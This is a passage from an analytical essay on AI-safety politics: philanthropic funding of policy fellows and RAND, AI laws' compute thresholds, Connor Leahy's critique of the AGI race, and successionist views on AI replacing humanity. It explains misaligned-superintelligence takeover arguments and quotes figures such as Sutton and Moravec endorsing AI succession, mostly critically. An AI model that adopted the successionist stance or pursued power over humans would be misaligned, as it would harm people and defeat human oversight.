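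Open Philanthropy incubated the programme and provided almost $3 million for the first class in 2022. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give much of their money, added $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies in which their funder has a stake.

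Zwetsloot answered that he had run the programme independently from the start, that Horizon took no policy positions, and that it refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. Fellows and their hosts decided what to work on, and one project was auditing AI tools for fairness. He said some former employees of AI companies were quite critical of those companies. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and reported that some fellows had published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI.

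This is a good answer to the suggestion that Open Philanthropy gave the fellows orders, but a donor who wants Congress to worry about catastrophe doesn't need to give orders if the people who apply already worry about it. A donor's influence can also outlast the grant. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Founders Pledge reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. It recommends Horizon to donors, so it presents this as a success.

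Lazzaro calls the influence covert, which is unfair because Open Philanthropy publishes its grants and the senators knew who was paying their fellows, though voters probably did not. In December 2023 Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology firms were also helping to pay for a different group of AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

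Nobody has publicly identified a bill or amendment that would have read differently without a Horizon fellow. Two profiles on Horizon's own site mention fellows who worked on export controls for advanced chips. Many effective altruists support these controls, but so do national security officials who have never worried about superintelligence.

### RAND and President Biden's order

The evidence is better for RAND, a large research organisation that does much of its work for the American government. President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. That month RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told staff at an internal meeting that their analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". In December Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for Section 4, which covers the dangers of the most powerful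 models. A RAND spokesperson described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

In September 2024, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded documents from RAND. In his letter, he pointed out that the order contains all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to Congress less than six weeks before it was signed. He also wrote that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 and that Matheny sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body that helps choose the company's directors.

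Cruz wanted to portray the order as a plan for censorship, and he wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. The six matching recommendations are still striking. Alstott may have persuaded the White House, or he may have publicly recommended what officials had already decided to do. Matheny had worked in Biden's White House before he joined RAND, so he didn't need Open Philanthropy's money to get officials there to listen to him.

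The money paid for more people to work on the subject. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2024) describes a further $2.5 million, to be spent at Matheny's discretion, which he put into policy training and research. RAND takes in more than $300 million a year, so these grants were too small to buy control of the organisation, but they were large enough to expand its work on AI. RAND very probably influenced Section 4, but nothing in Politico's findings or Cruz's letter suggests that it weakened the sections on civil rights or workers.

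### Bletchley

The British government moved faster than the American one. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT. It chose Ian Hogarth as chair, an investor in AI companies who had just warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to "God-like AI". His advisers included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, and the Center for AI Safety was among the taskforce's first partners. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government has since renamed the AI Security Institute.

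On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and also mentioned bias and privacy. Before the summit, more than a hundred trade unions, campaigners and researchers complained to Sunak that he was leaving out the communities and workers most affected by AI.

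Vice-President Kamala Harris made a similar objection in London on the summit's first day. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) quotes her question about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs: "is that not existential for her?"

Britain is the critics' strongest example. It had no general law on AI, and in February 2024 the government offered £10 million, a tenth of what it had given the taskforce, to help existing regulators, such as those for privacy and medicines, deal with AI. The institute later studied effects on society too, but it could not fine a company for discrimination. Even in Britain, nobody has shown that ministers would have given the £100 million to regulators instead if they had not been worried about catastrophe.

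### The sums

The largest known gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute a holding of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu, which the institute valued at about $665 million. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on reducing the dangers of future AI by October 2023. Several new policy groups with links to effective altruism had just opened in Washington, and the Center for AI Safety had recently registered its first federal lobbyist.

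By comparison, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022 alone, according to Lazzaro. That figure covers everything from taxes to antitrust, so the amount for AI was much smaller. The philanthropic totals also need adjusting. Open Philanthropy's total covers several years and includes much technical research. Buterin's gift was a single windfall, and if the institute had kept all of it and earned 5% a year, it would have had about $33 million annually for all its work.

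The donors had money and connections, but the companies could spend more on lobbying every year and had long-established contacts in Washington. The donors' advantage was starting early. Few people in Congress understood AI in 2023, and a dozen informed staff members could matter more than millions of dollars in conventional lobbying. That advantage was shrinking as more organisations lobbied on AI. The research group OpenSecrets counted more than 450 in 2023, up from 158 the year before.

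In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024), a law professor who directed a centre on AI risk, doubted that the network had achieved much. Frazier noted that the pause letter had not slowed anyone down and that regulation had not changed the leading laboratories' plans.

### What the laws contain

People who disagree about AI can all support "safety" because the word is vague. Wang contrasts the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treated discrimination as a safety problem, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill concerned mainly with mass casualties and enormous financial damage. A model could meet the safety standard in either document without meeting the one in the other.

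Biden's order, the EU's AI Act and SB 1047 all single out powerful models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The American threshold was 10^26 and the European one is 10^25, ten times lower. Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but well below the American one.

| | Catastrophic risk | Discrimination | Work | Privacy |
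|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order (October 2023) | Developers report training plans, security and test results for models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences | Guidance on hiring, housing and public benefits; a report on AI in criminal justice | Principles for employers on job losses and monitoring | Review of personal data that agencies buy; research on protecting it |
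| EU AI Act (2024) | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10^25 operations, test them, reduce risks and report serious incidents | Ban on social scoring; duties for systems used in hiring, credit and policing | Ban on most emotion recognition at work; duties for software that manages staff | Ban on building face databases by indiscriminate scraping; limits on live face recognition by police |
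| SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | Safety plans, a means of shutdown and outside audits for models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | None | Protection for employees who report dangers | None |

These differences affect programs like the one that rated defendants in Florida, which is too small to meet any computing threshold. SB 1047 would not have covered such programs. Biden's order told the attorney general to study them, and the EU act classes many of them as high-risk, so their makers must check the data for bias and allow for human oversight.

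Ahmed told Overthink that the catastrophic-risk part of Biden's order had taken energy away from more ordinary ways of regulating AI. Officials have limited time, but the order gave the work on civil rights, jobs and privacy to several other departments. Omidyar Network's *Biden Administration made two announcements on AI* (2023) praised the order for supporting workers as well as setting safety standards. In March 2024 the White House told federal agencies to check for discrimination in AI that affects people's rights, and to stop using that AI if they could not meet minimum standards by December.

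The critics' complaint about legal force is stronger. The order's main compulsory duty on private AI developers was the reporting rule for very large models, which rested on the Defense Production Act, a national security law. For discrimination by private companies, Biden mostly asked agencies to write guidance or enforce existing law. The causes of this difference predate ChatGPT. In July 2022 a House committee approved a privacy bill that would also have required large companies to assess their algorithms for discrimination. It stalled, partly because California's politicians feared it would override their state's stronger privacy law. Biden could not impose that requirement by executive order, and President Trump revoked the order he did issue in January 2025.

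The European Union's AI Act addressed present harms first. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 contained bans and a list of high-risk uses, but no special rules for general-purpose models. Legislators later added rules for these models, with support from both camps. The Future of Life Institute campaigned for them, and in April 2023 Gebru and other ethics researchers also urged the EU not to exempt such models. The act lost some protection before it passed. The European Parliament had voted for a full ban on live face recognition in public places, but national governments insisted on exceptions for the police. They wanted these exceptions for policing and security, not because of warnings about extinction.

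SB 1047 never covered AI's present harms, but other bills before California's legislature did. One of them, AB 2930, would have required companies to check automated decisions for discrimination. Its author shelved it at the end of August 2024, after businesses opposed it and amendments narrowed it to employment. That same week, legislators passed SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm had co-sponsored. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic obtained changes to it and then said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

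Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. An AI ethics researcher might have made the same objection. But the veto did not help people whom employers had rejected using an algorithm, and it spared the largest AI companies the duties that the safety network had wanted to impose.

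## Critics who fear extinction themselves, and the dispute over replacing humanity

On 5 December 2023 the Financial Times released a *Tech Tonic* podcast episode about the beliefs behind the pursuit of human-level AI. Two guests, Timnit Gebru and Connor Leahy, explained why they worried about the Extropians' continuing influence. They disagree about much else. Gebru thinks talk of extinction hides the damage AI already does, while Leahy, who then ran the AI safety company Conjecture, thinks AI will probably destroy humanity unless governments stop the race to build it.

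Anders Sandberg, a regular on the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s, still called himself an extropian when Madhumita Murgia interviewed him. In the interview's opening, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, he said the human condition is great but technology could probably make it better. Genetic Literacy Project's *'Intelligence explosion'* (2024) reprints more of the interview, including his version of I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines. Murgia called the result "a kind of AI god". Sandberg hoped people would then control their own evolution, each changing body and mind "according to my life project", and that humanity would terraform planets. He was describing people who choose to change themselves, which is different from machines replacing them.

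According to the summary *Superintelligent AI* (2023), Gebru argued that the beliefs of people who build AI influence both the technology and its effects on society. Leahy agrees, and has since explained at length which beliefs he means.

### Connor Leahy and "The Compendium"

Leahy, a German-American born in the mid-1990s, once held the hopes he now attacks. In Everlast AI's *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM*, a German interview from the summer of 2026, he recalls deciding at 16 or 17 to build AGI because it could automate science and cure every disease. A few years later he realised that anything powerful enough to do that would be dangerous, but he expected the problem around 2040 until OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019. He built his own copy of the model at 24, and in 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that gave away large language models.

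Leahy says he left open-source work because his colleagues were not fundamentally interested in safety. By his own later standards, EleutherAI's models contributed to the AI race. After leaving, he founded Conjecture, which he led until 2026, and advised ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to ban superintelligence. He is now ControlAI's US director, according to Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*.

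In 2024 Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, in *The Compendium*, tried to put the whole case about extinction in one document for readers with no technical background. (Gabriel Alfour's co-authors, besides Leahy, were Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi.) They wrote that "well-resourced, ideologically motivated individuals" were driving a corporate race to AGI, that large technology companies now backed them, and that governments soon would. Leahy described the groups in the race that November in the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, a podcast episode:

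- Utopists think they must build AGI first because they are the good people and will use it to create a wonderful world. Leahy puts Dario Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and many effective altruists here.
- Big Tech companies want power, whether or not they believe in the utopia, and now supply most of the money and computers.
- Accelerationists think technology is good in itself, so they oppose anything that slows it down.
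- Zealots want AI to replace humanity. Leahy considers them a small group with some famous members.
- Opportunists were in cryptocurrency before this and will follow the money elsewhere.

Leahy considers the utopists the biggest problem. He calls large companies "more evil" but also more predictable, and therefore easier to regulate. Someone who expects paradise, he argues, can justify almost anything that brings it closer. Torres makes nearly the same argument. Both versions share a weakness, since most people with grand hopes still accept limits on what they will do to achieve them. Leahy's example is FTX, but Bankman-Fried's motives are disputed.

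He also argued in 2024 that nobody could understand the race in purely economic terms, because it had made no sense as an investment before the recent excitement. By 2026 he was telling Everlast AI that the companies' business plan was to replace all human labour, and that their valuations made sense only if investors believed it would work. He said that when he talked to chief executives about his own company's safety work, they asked only how many workers they could dismiss if they bought the product. Both accounts can be true of different years, and together they suggest that the ideology mattered most at the start and that the race could now continue without it.

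### The charge that companies captured AI safety

Leahy and colleagues also wrote that the companies racing to AGI had "co-opted" many efforts in AI safety and governance. Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that people from organisations around Open Philanthropy tell officials in Washington that AI could kill everybody, but say no when the officials ask whether they should ban it. He thinks the movement contains two factions that mistake each other for allies, one that wants to prevent AGI and another that accepts it as long as the right people are in charge. He said he wanted to "drive a wedge" between them.

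His description of the two factions is accurate, but "co-opted" suggests that companies captured a movement that had once opposed them. Yudkowsky's institute set out in 2000 to build superintelligence, and in 2008 Shane Legg was already defending the plan to build it first. Many people in AI safety wanted AGI before any company paid them. Some of those with close ties to the companies have also criticized them, as METR did in its review of Anthropic's risk report.

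ControlAI's *The Race to AGI* compares the companies' methods to those of older industries that spread doubt to delay regulation. Leahy's favourite illustration is a Senate hearing in May 2023, where Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Leahy makes Altman's evasive answer sound like a lie by saying he replied that this was exactly what he had meant. Altman actually answered the question about jobs without correcting the misreading, and later in the hearing said that the technology could "go quite wrong".

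Leahy is angriest about what supporters call the "entente" strategy, in which the United States and its allies would get to powerful AI before China. He accuses Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and parts of RAND of frightening the American government into building the AI that the utopists want, though he gives no evidence that they are insincere. His argument against the strategy itself is better. He rejects the common description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. He says nobody knows how to control AGI, so if China builds it, everyone dies, and if America races too, everyone dies slightly sooner.

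This follows if the chance of keeping control is close to zero. An official who thinks the winner has a 40% chance of keeping control, and who strongly prefers an American winner, may still want to race. But she should still prefer an agreement to stop if racing cuts that chance from 40% to 10%, provided she can check that China is complying. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how hard AI is to control and whether inspectors could detect cheating.

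Leahy has become blunter about ideology. "Many of them are transhumanists," he told Everlast AI about the people who work at the leading companies. "They want humans to be replaced or improved." He called the ideology a religion or cult with great power in Silicon Valley, and said the other people who talk this way are nihilists who want money and don't care what happens. His account is useful because he has dined with Amodei and spoken many times with Altman, but it is one campaigner's impression of his acquaintances. He also groups together two very different wishes, since a person who wants a drug that doubles her lifespan wants improvement but may be horrified by the idea of replacement.

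One of his anecdotes doesn't fit the theory about Silicon Valley's religion. He describes a friend, a leading safety researcher, who gave up trying to control superintelligence after coming to believe that Anthropic's Claude had true goodness in it and could run the world. If the story is accurate, talking to Claude persuaded the friend, without any need for Extropian writing.

### Leahy and Gebru compared

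In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) divide the people who argue about AI risk into those who warn of existential catastrophe, accelerationists, and critical scholars. Leahy belongs in the first group and Gebru in the third, but their views on several points are closer than this grouping suggests.

| | Leahy | Gebru |
|---|---|---|
| Why companies build AGI | Utopists began the race and Big Tech now pays for it | Ideologies descended from eugenics supplied the goal and much of the early money |
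| State of the technology | Humanity could lose control within 18 months, he said in mid-2026 | AGI is an undefined system that nobody can properly test |
| Main danger | Loss of control, then extinction | Discrimination, exploited labour and concentrated power |
| View of present harms | "Massive costs", though not deadly ones | The harms that regulators should deal with first |
| Remedy | Make it a crime even to try to build superintelligence, with inspections between countries | Build systems for specific tasks and make companies prove they are safe |
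| AGI in the distant future | For humanity to decide democratically | Nobody should build it |

Gebru and her co-authors complained in 2023 that warnings about powerful digital minds let companies escape blame. That complaint is hard to apply to Leahy's warnings, because he names the executives he holds responsible and compares them to tobacco companies. He also takes present harms seriously. He told the Future of Life Institute that AI had made scams easier to mass-produce and was ruining artists, and he told Everlast AI that governments should regulate AI companions and social media like gambling or alcohol.

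Their remedies would still affect different companies. A ban on superintelligence would leave biased hiring programs on the market, while Gebru's rule would keep out many general assistants even if they could never threaten anyone's survival. Leahy is inclined to let people keep tools like ChatGPT, but he also thinks existing models might already be enough to cause a catastrophe if they became cheaper and more widespread. When asked how likely this was, he lowered his estimate from 30–40% to "maybe 10%" within one answer, which makes it a poor basis for a law.

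### People who welcome a successor

Both Leahy and the TESCREAL critics are alarmed by successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Its advocates usually compare this to parenthood. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec wrote approvingly of a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In *Robot* (1999), he called such machines our children and humanity's best hope for a long-term future, and concluded that we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He asked readers not to see being outlived by robots as a failure, just as parents do not think their lives have failed because their children outlive them.

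Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a machine by rewarding it for success), is probably the most distinguished living successionist. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes him as saying that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession, whether to machines or to people enhanced by AI, is inevitable for four reasons: no single authority can decide for all of humanity; researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.

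Even if all four premises are true, they support only a prediction. Everyone's death is inevitable too, and people reasonably resist it. To show that people should not resist being replaced, Sutton needs a further premise, that the successors' lives would be at least as valuable as ours. He tends to supply it by asking people to take pride in what they have made. Leahy is also trying to make Sutton's first premise false by campaigning for an international ban.

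Jacobin also reports that Google co-founder Larry Page called superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness as "speciesist", meaning prejudiced in favour of one's own species. The story comes largely from Elon Musk, who says Page used the word against him and who later became Page's business rival.

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, is more demanding about what should replace us. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) describes a symposium that Faggella held at a San Francisco mansion in June 2025, called "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind". He defines a worthy successor as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself". He thinks it would have to be conscious and able to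 keep developing new powers, so a machine that felt nothing and turned the galaxy into paper clips would be unworthy. He fears that companies will build an unworthy successor by accident, and for that reason he too wants governments to restrain the AI race.

Successionists have one strong argument, which is that if a machine could think, feel and care about others as deeply as a person, its life would matter even if it were made of silicon. This supports giving such machines moral consideration alongside people, but it does not justify replacing people with them, just as the birth of a wiser and happier child would not justify killing its parents. Nobody yet knows how to tell whether a machine feels anything, so successionists could also replace humanity with machines that have no inner life.

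It is unclear how many people in the industry think this way. Leahy describes the people he calls zealots as a relatively small camp. Torres calls the idea wildly popular in Silicon Valley and cites Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many AI workers who think it would be good to wipe people out. Lanier says some of them consider having "a bio baby" unethical. Leahy and Torres are both going by the people they happen to meet.

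### Thiel's pause and Musk's post

Remarks by two very rich men brought the subject to a wider public. In June 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel said "Uh", then "Well, I don't know", and complained that the question contained many others. Thiel said yes when Douthat asked again.

Thiel's pause spread widely online, but what he said next is better evidence of his views. He wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, and become immortal. He did not want to become software: "I'd rather have my body." As Torres accepts, this is old-fashioned transhumanism, and Thiel does not appear to want autonomous machines to take over. He may simply have hesitated over whether a radically altered person would still count as human, which is a fair question.

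Musk wrote on X on 5 October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the operating system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects the reactions to his post. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wrote that the world's richest man was "ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball of OpenAI said Musk was claiming that people were building a successor species.

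In August 2014, Musk wrote that he hoped we were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". Twelve years later he used the same image but called that outcome a success. He did not say that humans should die out, and a bootloader stays on the computer after it has done its job. But Page had supposedly called him a speciesist for defending humanity, and Musk now owns one of the companies trying to build superintelligence.

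### Torres and "pro-extinctionism"

Vox defines AI successionists as people who think AI is our rightful heir and that we should hand the world over to it, even if we go extinct. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects that the term covers people who want machines to displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island" but excludes most of the culprits, who want to become posthuman themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist and sees their quarrel as being over which kind of extinction is best.

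Torres describes the agenda as first creating or becoming a new posthuman species, then letting it replace humanity. Some people accept the first step but reject the second, hoping that ordinary humans and posthumans could live side by side. Torres calls this the coexistence view and thinks it is hopeless. Torres argues that unenhanced people would not last long, because they would contribute nothing to a posthuman economy and would use land and energy that the new species could put to other purposes.

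Altman is a pro-extinctionist by this test, because he thinks we must merge with machines to survive and has signed up with Nectome, which proposes to preserve his brain for uploading. Torres also includes Amodei, who has written that digital minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", while warning of the risks. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out. Amodei's words express a hope about what people might become, and Torres infers extinction from a forecast about what would happen afterwards.

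### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Torres applied the charge most aggressively to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the two people best known for trying to prevent extinction. They published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. He also appeared with Leahy on *The AI Doomers*, a podcast episode in which both argued for a global halt.

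Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers build a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, without designing its goals. Whatever drives emerge may match the engineers' wishes only in training. Similarly, evolution shaped our ancestors to seek calories, but their descendants invented sweeteners that have none. A superintelligence with slightly wrong drives would pursue them with all the resources on Earth, and people would die as a side effect. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one. Yudkowsky and Soares call for a treaty under which governments would monitor all large collections of AI chips. The limit for anyone outside the monitoring system could be as low as eight of the best chips of 2024, and governments would destroy illegal data centres by force if necessary.

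In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) warn of humans losing control of AI, and also of misuse by malicious people, war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule.

Torres agrees with the book that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, however, Torres accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding what they want. Torres argues that the book's title should say everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence soon, because the two still hope that somebody will build it later. MIRI wrote in a footnote to a 2024 report that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic and would squander a great deal of potential". Readers who support the treaty deserve to know about this hope. But the footnote is public, and Yudkowsky has been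 describing his hopes for a transhuman future since the 1990s, so the accusation that he hides them is weak.

The more serious accusation depends on two meanings of extinction. Terminal extinction means that our species dies out, and final extinction means that it also leaves no posthuman descendants. Torres says Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction, and quotes Yudkowsky telling the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he was not concerned about being replaced by a better organism: "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better." Yudkowsky also told Faggella that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about one another and had fun, "I would ultimately make that trade-off". He added that this is not the choice we face.

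That last answer is damaging, even though it is hypothetical. Yudkowsky could have said that he would not kill eight billion people who had not agreed to die, but he said the opposite. He has also compared having an ordinary child, when a transhuman one is possible, to deliberately having "a very crippled child". Anyone who accepts that comparison is still ranking lives as eugenicists did.

Torres's case gets weaker support from another quotation, in which Yudkowsky imagines that you might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and turn the planet into a park. Truthdig prints the line without its context, as if it were a plan to get rid of people. Yudkowsky had just pictured future minds living on computers around the Sun, and wondered whether sentiment might lead people to preserve the Earth. He also said he saw the case for letting an existing person choose eternal youth and refuse any brain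 upgrade, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to eliminate unenhanced people.

None of this shows whether the book's main argument is right. A person with repellent views about the distant future can still be correct that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and Torres largely agrees with him about that. They disagree about whether anybody ever could. Torres cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares permanent control of a self-rewriting system to a perpetual motion machine. No law rules out safe AI the way physics rules out perpetual motion, but small risks do accumulate. If control had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year, it would probably fail within about 700 years, a short time for people who plan for billions of years.

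### Whether changed descendants mean extinction

In Torres's vocabulary, it would be a terminal extinction if people freely took treatments over three centuries that made them healthier, cleverer and longer-lived, until nobody alive belonged to *Homo sapiens*. It would also be a terminal extinction if a machine killed everyone next year and filled the galaxy with happy digital minds. This puts a person who hopes for the first outcome in the same class as one who would welcome the second, though only the second involves killing anyone. Biologists already distinguish a lineage that ends from one that gradually becomes a new species, and call the latter pseudoextinction.

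Torres has particular trouble objecting to gradual replacement, because they do not think a peaceful, voluntary extinction would be bad in itself. If a species may choose to die out without descendants, it is hard to see why it could not also choose to be succeeded by altered ones. Torres would have to object that people would not really be free to choose.

That objection has some force. Parents might feel forced to enhance their children so that the children could compete for jobs, and Torres's doubts about coexistence are reasonable. Leahy makes the same point with a joke that chimpanzees did not get new jobs when humans arrived. Strong groups sometimes protect weaker ones that bring them no profit, as rich countries support retired people, but retired people can vote. Ordinary humans would be relying on the goodwill of beings they could not influence. Torres therefore has a good case that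 some transhumanists are reckless about what would follow, but calling them "pro-extinctionist" confuses recklessness with wanting our species to die out.

Uploading is harder to classify as survival or extinction. Torres argues in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that an uploaded mind would not be the person who was scanned, since a computer could run two copies in different countries and one person cannot be in both places. If that is right, a world in which everyone has uploaded is one in which everyone has died and left behind a convincing imitation. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from such cases that what matters in survival is that someone continues your memories, character and plans, even if that person is not strictly you. Altman would need a view like Parfit's to be right, but Thiel would not, because he wants to keep his body.

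Consent is therefore a better test than species membership. Leahy applied it to AGI when he told the Future of Life Institute that he shouldn't get to choose whether humanity ever builds AGI, and that it is close to evil for anyone to impose that choice by building it first. The writer Scott Alexander, by contrast, warned in October 2026 that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres reads this as another demand for a posthuman takeover, and replies in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want digital beings to run things.

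For now, Torres, Leahy, Yudkowsky and Soares could all support the same treaty against superintelligence. Torres would want it to be permanent, Yudkowsky and Soares would want it to end once people knew how to build superintelligence safely, and Leahy would put the question to a vote.

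## What laboratory leaders promise and what AI researchers believe

Gebru, Torres and Leahy all assume that many people who run AI laboratories hold extraordinary hopes and act on them. The leaders have published their hopes, often with predicted dates. Other researchers have reported their expectations in several surveys, and anyone can compare OpenAI's decisions over more than ten years with its founders' words.

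### Andreessen and the accelerationists

Marc Andreessen invests in AI companies through his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, but does not run a laboratory. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He believes that more technology can solve any material problem. He wants to raise everyone's energy use to the level of rich countries and then multiply it a thousandfold. He also thinks the population could grow to 50 billion before people settle other planets, but he gives no dates for any of this.

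Andreessen also argues that slowing AI causes deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder". He counts only the people whom faster development would save. A drug company could make the same argument against safety trials, but regulators also consider the patients whom a bad drug would kill. Andreessen does not estimate how many people faster AI development would save or how many it would kill. He lists both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas that demoralise society, grouping Yudkowsky's concerns with Gebru's.

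In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Marc Andreessen writes, "We are not Utopians," meaning that he takes people as they are and opposes central planning. Meyer (2023) rejected this claim in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. As with Max More's principles, whether the manifesto is utopian depends on whether the word means an imposed blueprint or any promise of a radically better world.

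404 Media noticed that Andreessen had "e/acc", for effective accelerationism, in his Twitter handle and that he linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders. Forbes later identified one of them, "Beff Jezos", as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Verdon argues that life spreads because it is good at using up energy, so civilisation should seek ever more energy and build AGI to get it. Even if the physics is right, the fact that something tends to happen is no reason to want it. Some accelerationists would accept AI replacing humanity, but Andreessen insists that people will always be technology's masters.

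### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a more careful forecast, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024. He avoided the term AGI and wrote of "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, could work alone for weeks, and would run as millions of copies at once. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, or much later.

Amodei bases his argument about medicine on a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, that he thinks account for more than half of all progress in biology. One is the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. The same few people often make several such discoveries. Amodei concludes that talent is the main bottleneck and that AI could make these discoveries at least ten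 times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years. He doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because cells grow at their own speed and many experiments have to wait for earlier ones.

Amodei expects this to eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan to about 150. After that, people might live as long as they wanted. The lifespan forecast is the weakest. He says it is on trend because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century but, as he acknowledges, that rise came mostly from preventing early deaths. Reaching 150 would require slowing ageing itself, and success against childhood infections is little evidence that anyone can do that.

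Amodei dislikes it when AI leaders talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", and he thinks talk of uploaded minds and space travel puts most people off. He objects largely to the tone. He thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, and he shares the transhumanist hope for a world where people choose their own biology and need not age. He is less hopeful about the economy than Andreessen, who believes that human wants are infinite, so there will always be jobs, and that a universal basic income would turn people into "zoo animals". Amodei expects AI to become so cheap and capable that most people may have nothing of economic value to offer, and he thinks a basic income might be a small part of the answer.

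In January 2026 Amodei published a companion essay about the dangers of AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found it entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before.

### Altman's singularity

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He expected abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s, which in theory would let people have anything else. By 2035, he wrote, people might be starting to colonise space or connecting their brains to computers, though "the merge happens slowly". He also expected whole classes of jobs to disappear. He proposed first making sure that AI does what people collectively want, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Mowshowitz replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that things go badly by default and that Altman was trying to persuade readers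 otherwise.

Demis Hassabis of DeepMind told an interviewer the same month that AGI would begin to arrive in 2030. He said that if it solved problems such as disease and energy, people would "colonize the galaxy". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) collects this and similar statements.

| Who | Forecast | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
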